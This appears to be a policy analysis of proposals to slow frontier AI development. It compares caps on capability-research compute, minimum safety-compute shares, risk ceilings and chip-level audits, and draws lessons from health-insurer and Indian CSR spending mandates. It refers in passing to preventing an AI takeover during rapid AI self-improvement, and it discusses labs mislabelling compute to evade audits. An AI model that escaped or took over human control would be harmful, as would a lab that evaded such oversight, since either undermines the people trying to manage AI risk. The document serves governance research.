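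The project's other two rules don't fix a share. One would bar labs from using a model to help with AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress most when models are improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

The other is a ceiling on risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe over a given period, and the government would keep each company below a limit. The project's example limit is about 1% per company per month, which assumes three companies and aims for a total risk of around 40%, as in Gan's calculations.

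If each of three companies ran a 1% risk a month, their combined risk would reach 42% over 18 months, which is how long the dangerous period would last at full speed. But slowing down makes the period longer. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a 60% risk, and the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. Both ceilings are very high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

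### Capping capability research instead

The second plan, by Dean and Larsen, limits capability research and sets no minimum for safety. They illustrate it with a made-up lab:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
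| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research, including the customer service that feeds back into training, falls from 66% to 20% of all compute. Of the 46 percentage points this frees up, 32 go to serving customers, so the lab could earn more revenue while slowing capability research.

The example also shows how easily a lab can raise safety's share of R&D compute without doing more safety work. Other research rises from 6% to 37% of R&D compute. Even if it had stayed at 4% of all compute, its share of R&D compute would have risen to 17%, only because capability research shrank.

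Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. A simple check gives a similar figure. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of its compute is as much as 66% was about 13 months earlier, so its capability researchers would have about 13 months' less growth in compute than without the cap. This delay doesn't grow over time, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap to gain more. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

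An alternative to a cap on compute is to make labs wait before they use new models in research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similarly good or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

### Accounting for every chip

Any of these rules needs a trustworthy record of what a lab's chips are doing. Dean and Larsen propose to produce one in five steps:

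1. The lab logs every job, including who started it, what type of chip ran it and for how long. For research, the log includes the code and data. For customer requests, it includes the model, the amount of text and, unless the customer has opted out of data retention, the conversation.
2. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The lab also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or new racks that weren't running yet.
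3. The lab converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
4. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects picked at random from those it didn't count as capability work.
5. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The conversion in step 3 can change the result a lot. If a lab runs 10,000 chip-hours of safety work on H100s and 90,000 chip-hours of other work on chips 2.5 times as fast, safety gets 10% of the chip-hours but only 4.3% of the computing power.

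Sorting the jobs is the hardest step. Westover and Sheffield point out that a regulator could avoid it by counting everything a lab does as capability work, but a lab under a cap would then have no room to shift compute to safety or to customers. They prefer a narrower definition and suggest dropping some exemptions if reviewers can't agree on them. Work that needs little compute hardly affects the totals, so reviewers don't have to classify it carefully.

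Checking a lab's labels with the random sample in step 4 would take little work. If a lab had mislabelled a tenth of the compute it reported as non-capability work, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled a fiftieth, one sample would catch it only 45% of the time, but a year of fortnightly samples almost certainly would. These figures assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from a short description, which they often couldn't if the work served both purposes.

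### How accurate the audits would be

Dean and Larsen estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. This is best read as a rough guess, because they published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

How much an error of that size matters depends on whether the rule caps capability research or sets a minimum for safety. If the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, a lab that reports 20% for capability research might be using 26%. Under the square-root assumption, its research would be about 14% faster than at 20%, and the cap would still achieve most of its purpose. But the same error would be larger than a 5% minimum for safety, so auditors couldn't tell whether a lab had met that minimum. If the 6% is relative to the reported figure, so that 20% could be about 21%, both rules are workable.

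Auditors also have to know how many chips a lab controls, because even a perfect log of half its chips leaves the other half unchecked. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI has this problem, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, auditors can't confirm that a lab is waiting to use its new model unless they know that no hidden chips are running it. Delaying only the big training runs would also let a lab keep improving its software, so capabilities might jump when training resumed.

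Even when auditors have good access, the public may not learn much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. Compute shares should be easier to publish than most of that evidence, because a few percentages reveal little about how a lab trains its models.

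### Amodei's essays

Anthropic's chief executive has also called for binding limits, but his proposals don't include a share for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gave no percentage.

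In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation. Amodei based it on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits on AI that improves itself
- pacing the frontier as a whole

None of these is a minimum share of money or compute. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants the government to block new models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

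Most of the numbers Amodei gives are periods of time. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls Anthropic's offer inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models lie ahead once AI starts improving itself. Waiting 14 days each time would add at most 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add a year to 18 months.

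Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He expects good choices to make the risks very small. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

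Like OpenAI's pauses, the delay wouldn't by itself count toward a required share. If the rule covered only compute, Anthropic's plan to move more than 100 engineers to safety wouldn't count either. At $1 million a year each, the engineers would cost about $100 million, or 6% of Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute.

### What the law requires

The main AI laws require large developers to publish, report and test. The entries for New York and Illinois draw on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

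| Law | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
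| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the models |

None of them sets a minimum share for safety. The EU comes closest, in the voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the act. Companies that sign it promise to give the people who manage systemic risks appropriate staff, money and compute, but the code lets the companies decide what is appropriate.

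California's law requires a lab to follow its own published framework, so if a lab wrote a 15% minimum share into its framework, the state could fine it for falling short. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, while falling short by one percentage point of its R&D compute would save Anthropic about $290 million a year. A lab can also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Dean and Larsen therefore suggest these frameworks only as a starting place for disclosing compute, and want the figures moved to financial disclosures, or another channel with real liability, as soon as possible.

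Federal proposals are still drafts, and much of the argument is over whether they should override state laws. Ball's 2025 draft relies on published frameworks, much like California's law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a later, leaked draft from Anthropic wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. In Part 2, Amodei says that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause even if they comply with the law, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

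### What happened when health insurers had a minimum share

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and quality improvement in plans for individuals and small employers, and at least 85% in plans for large employers. Insurers that fall short must refund the difference. In the first year, refunds came to about $1.1 billion.

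Lawmakers hoped the rule would lower premiums, but an insurer can also raise its percentage by paying out more. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers that had been below the minimum with those already above it. Premiums didn't change, but medical claims rose almost one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the minimum, by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market.

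The rule limits an insurer's margin to a percentage of premiums, so the insurer can earn more dollars when medical costs rise. An insurer at the 80% minimum keeps $20 of every $100 in premiums. To keep $24, it has to collect $120 and pay out $96 for medical care, so it has less reason to bargain hard with hospitals.

Some insurers also relabelled their spending. When the US health department tightened the rule in 2022, it described insurers that had counted office and marketing costs as quality improvement. Others had paid doctors and hospitals bonuses unrelated to the quality of care, so money they would have had to refund counted as medical spending instead.

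A lab would face similar temptations, with fewer checks. Most medical claims are payments to other companies for treatments that someone can look up, while a lab uses its safety compute internally. A minimum share would also weaken the lab's reasons to do safety work efficiently. If a new method gave the same results with half the compute, the lab would still have to use the other half on something that counted as safety.

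The refund is worth copying. A lab that missed its minimum could be required to give the missing chip-hours to outside safety researchers, which would remove most of what it gained by falling short. Those researchers might also use the compute better than a lab that never wanted to spend it on safety.

### India's 2% rule

Since April 2014, Indian companies above certain levels of profit, turnover or net worth have had to spend 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. At first, a company that hadn't spent the money only had to explain why. Since 2021, it has had to put unspent money into a designated account or fund, or pay a penalty.

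The law raised spending by companies that had been giving little. But *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that large companies that had been spending more than 2% cut back. *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) also found that companies that had given voluntarily gave less after the law. They spent more on advertising instead, which suggests that giving had helped them stand out until everyone had to do it.

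Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, estimated that the law also caused a 4.1% drop in the share prices of the companies it forced to spend on CSR.

Relabelling is harder to measure in India because few companies had to report this spending separately before the law. Some of the recorded increase may be old donations that companies counted for the first time. The rules exclude anything a company does in its normal course of business. A similar exclusion for AI labs would stop them from counting product improvements as safety, but it would also exclude a lot of safety work that makes models more useful.

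The cutbacks are a serious warning for AI, where one or two labs may do much more safety work than the rest. Suppose five labs each spend $25 billion on R&D compute. One gives 10% of it to safety and the others give 2%, for a total of $4.5 billion. If a law sets a 5% minimum and every lab settles there, the total rises to $6.25 billion, but the leading lab's safety spending falls by half. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the other four can turn the new compute into good research, compared with the leader.

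Amodei writes in Part 2 that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. If a legal minimum makes every lab look responsible, a lab has less to gain by doing more than the law requires. A regulator could forbid each lab from spending a smaller share than it has in the past, but labs that expected such a rule would have a reason to keep their share low until it took effect.

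### Spending rules or rules on results

Like a pledged share, a spending mandate ignores how much risk the money removes. If a law made two labs each spend $6.25 billion on safety, one might need only $2 billion to reach an acceptable level of risk, while the other might need $9 billion and remain too dangerous despite complying. With a ceiling on risk, each lab would spend what it needed and would gain from finding cheaper methods.

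But a risk ceiling depends on measuring the risk, which nobody can do well yet. If every billion dollars spent on safety halves the remaining risk and an assessor mistakes a 10% risk for 1%, the lab will stop spending about $3.3 billion too early. Companies will also press assessors for lower estimates. The AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk ceiling in principle, worries that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A compute share applies to every company equally, and it is easier to catch a regulator ignoring a violation.

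The project also doubts that a risk ceiling would encourage enough long-term research. A lab that has to stay under a 1% ceiling this month will pay for monitoring and safeguards that work now. It has little reason to pay for alignment research that might help in three years, which is where a minimum share would help most. But a constant limit on capability research adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, and the project thinks extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with the safety work.

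Rules based on a model's capabilities are a compromise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A lab wouldn't cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't account for later reinforcement learning, which could make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

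Other industries rely heavily on rules that specify results where regulators can test the product. Amodei has argued for treating frontier models like aircraft, with required technical tests, and no aviation regulator would accept a manufacturer's safety budget in place of test results. A law could likewise require AI safeguards to block known kinds of misuse, whatever that costs. But regulators can learn much less about future models from tests, so they would have less evidence for applying such a rule to the risks those models pose.

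A spending rule is easiest to justify for research that can't yet be evaluated with tests. A cap on capability research is easier to audit than a small minimum for safety. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that if nobody works out the enforcement details now, policymakers will adopt a flawed version later. The AI Futures Project proposes that labs and the government start with a trial minimum of 5–20% for safety compute, mainly to find out how much of the research the labs can publish without making it less useful.
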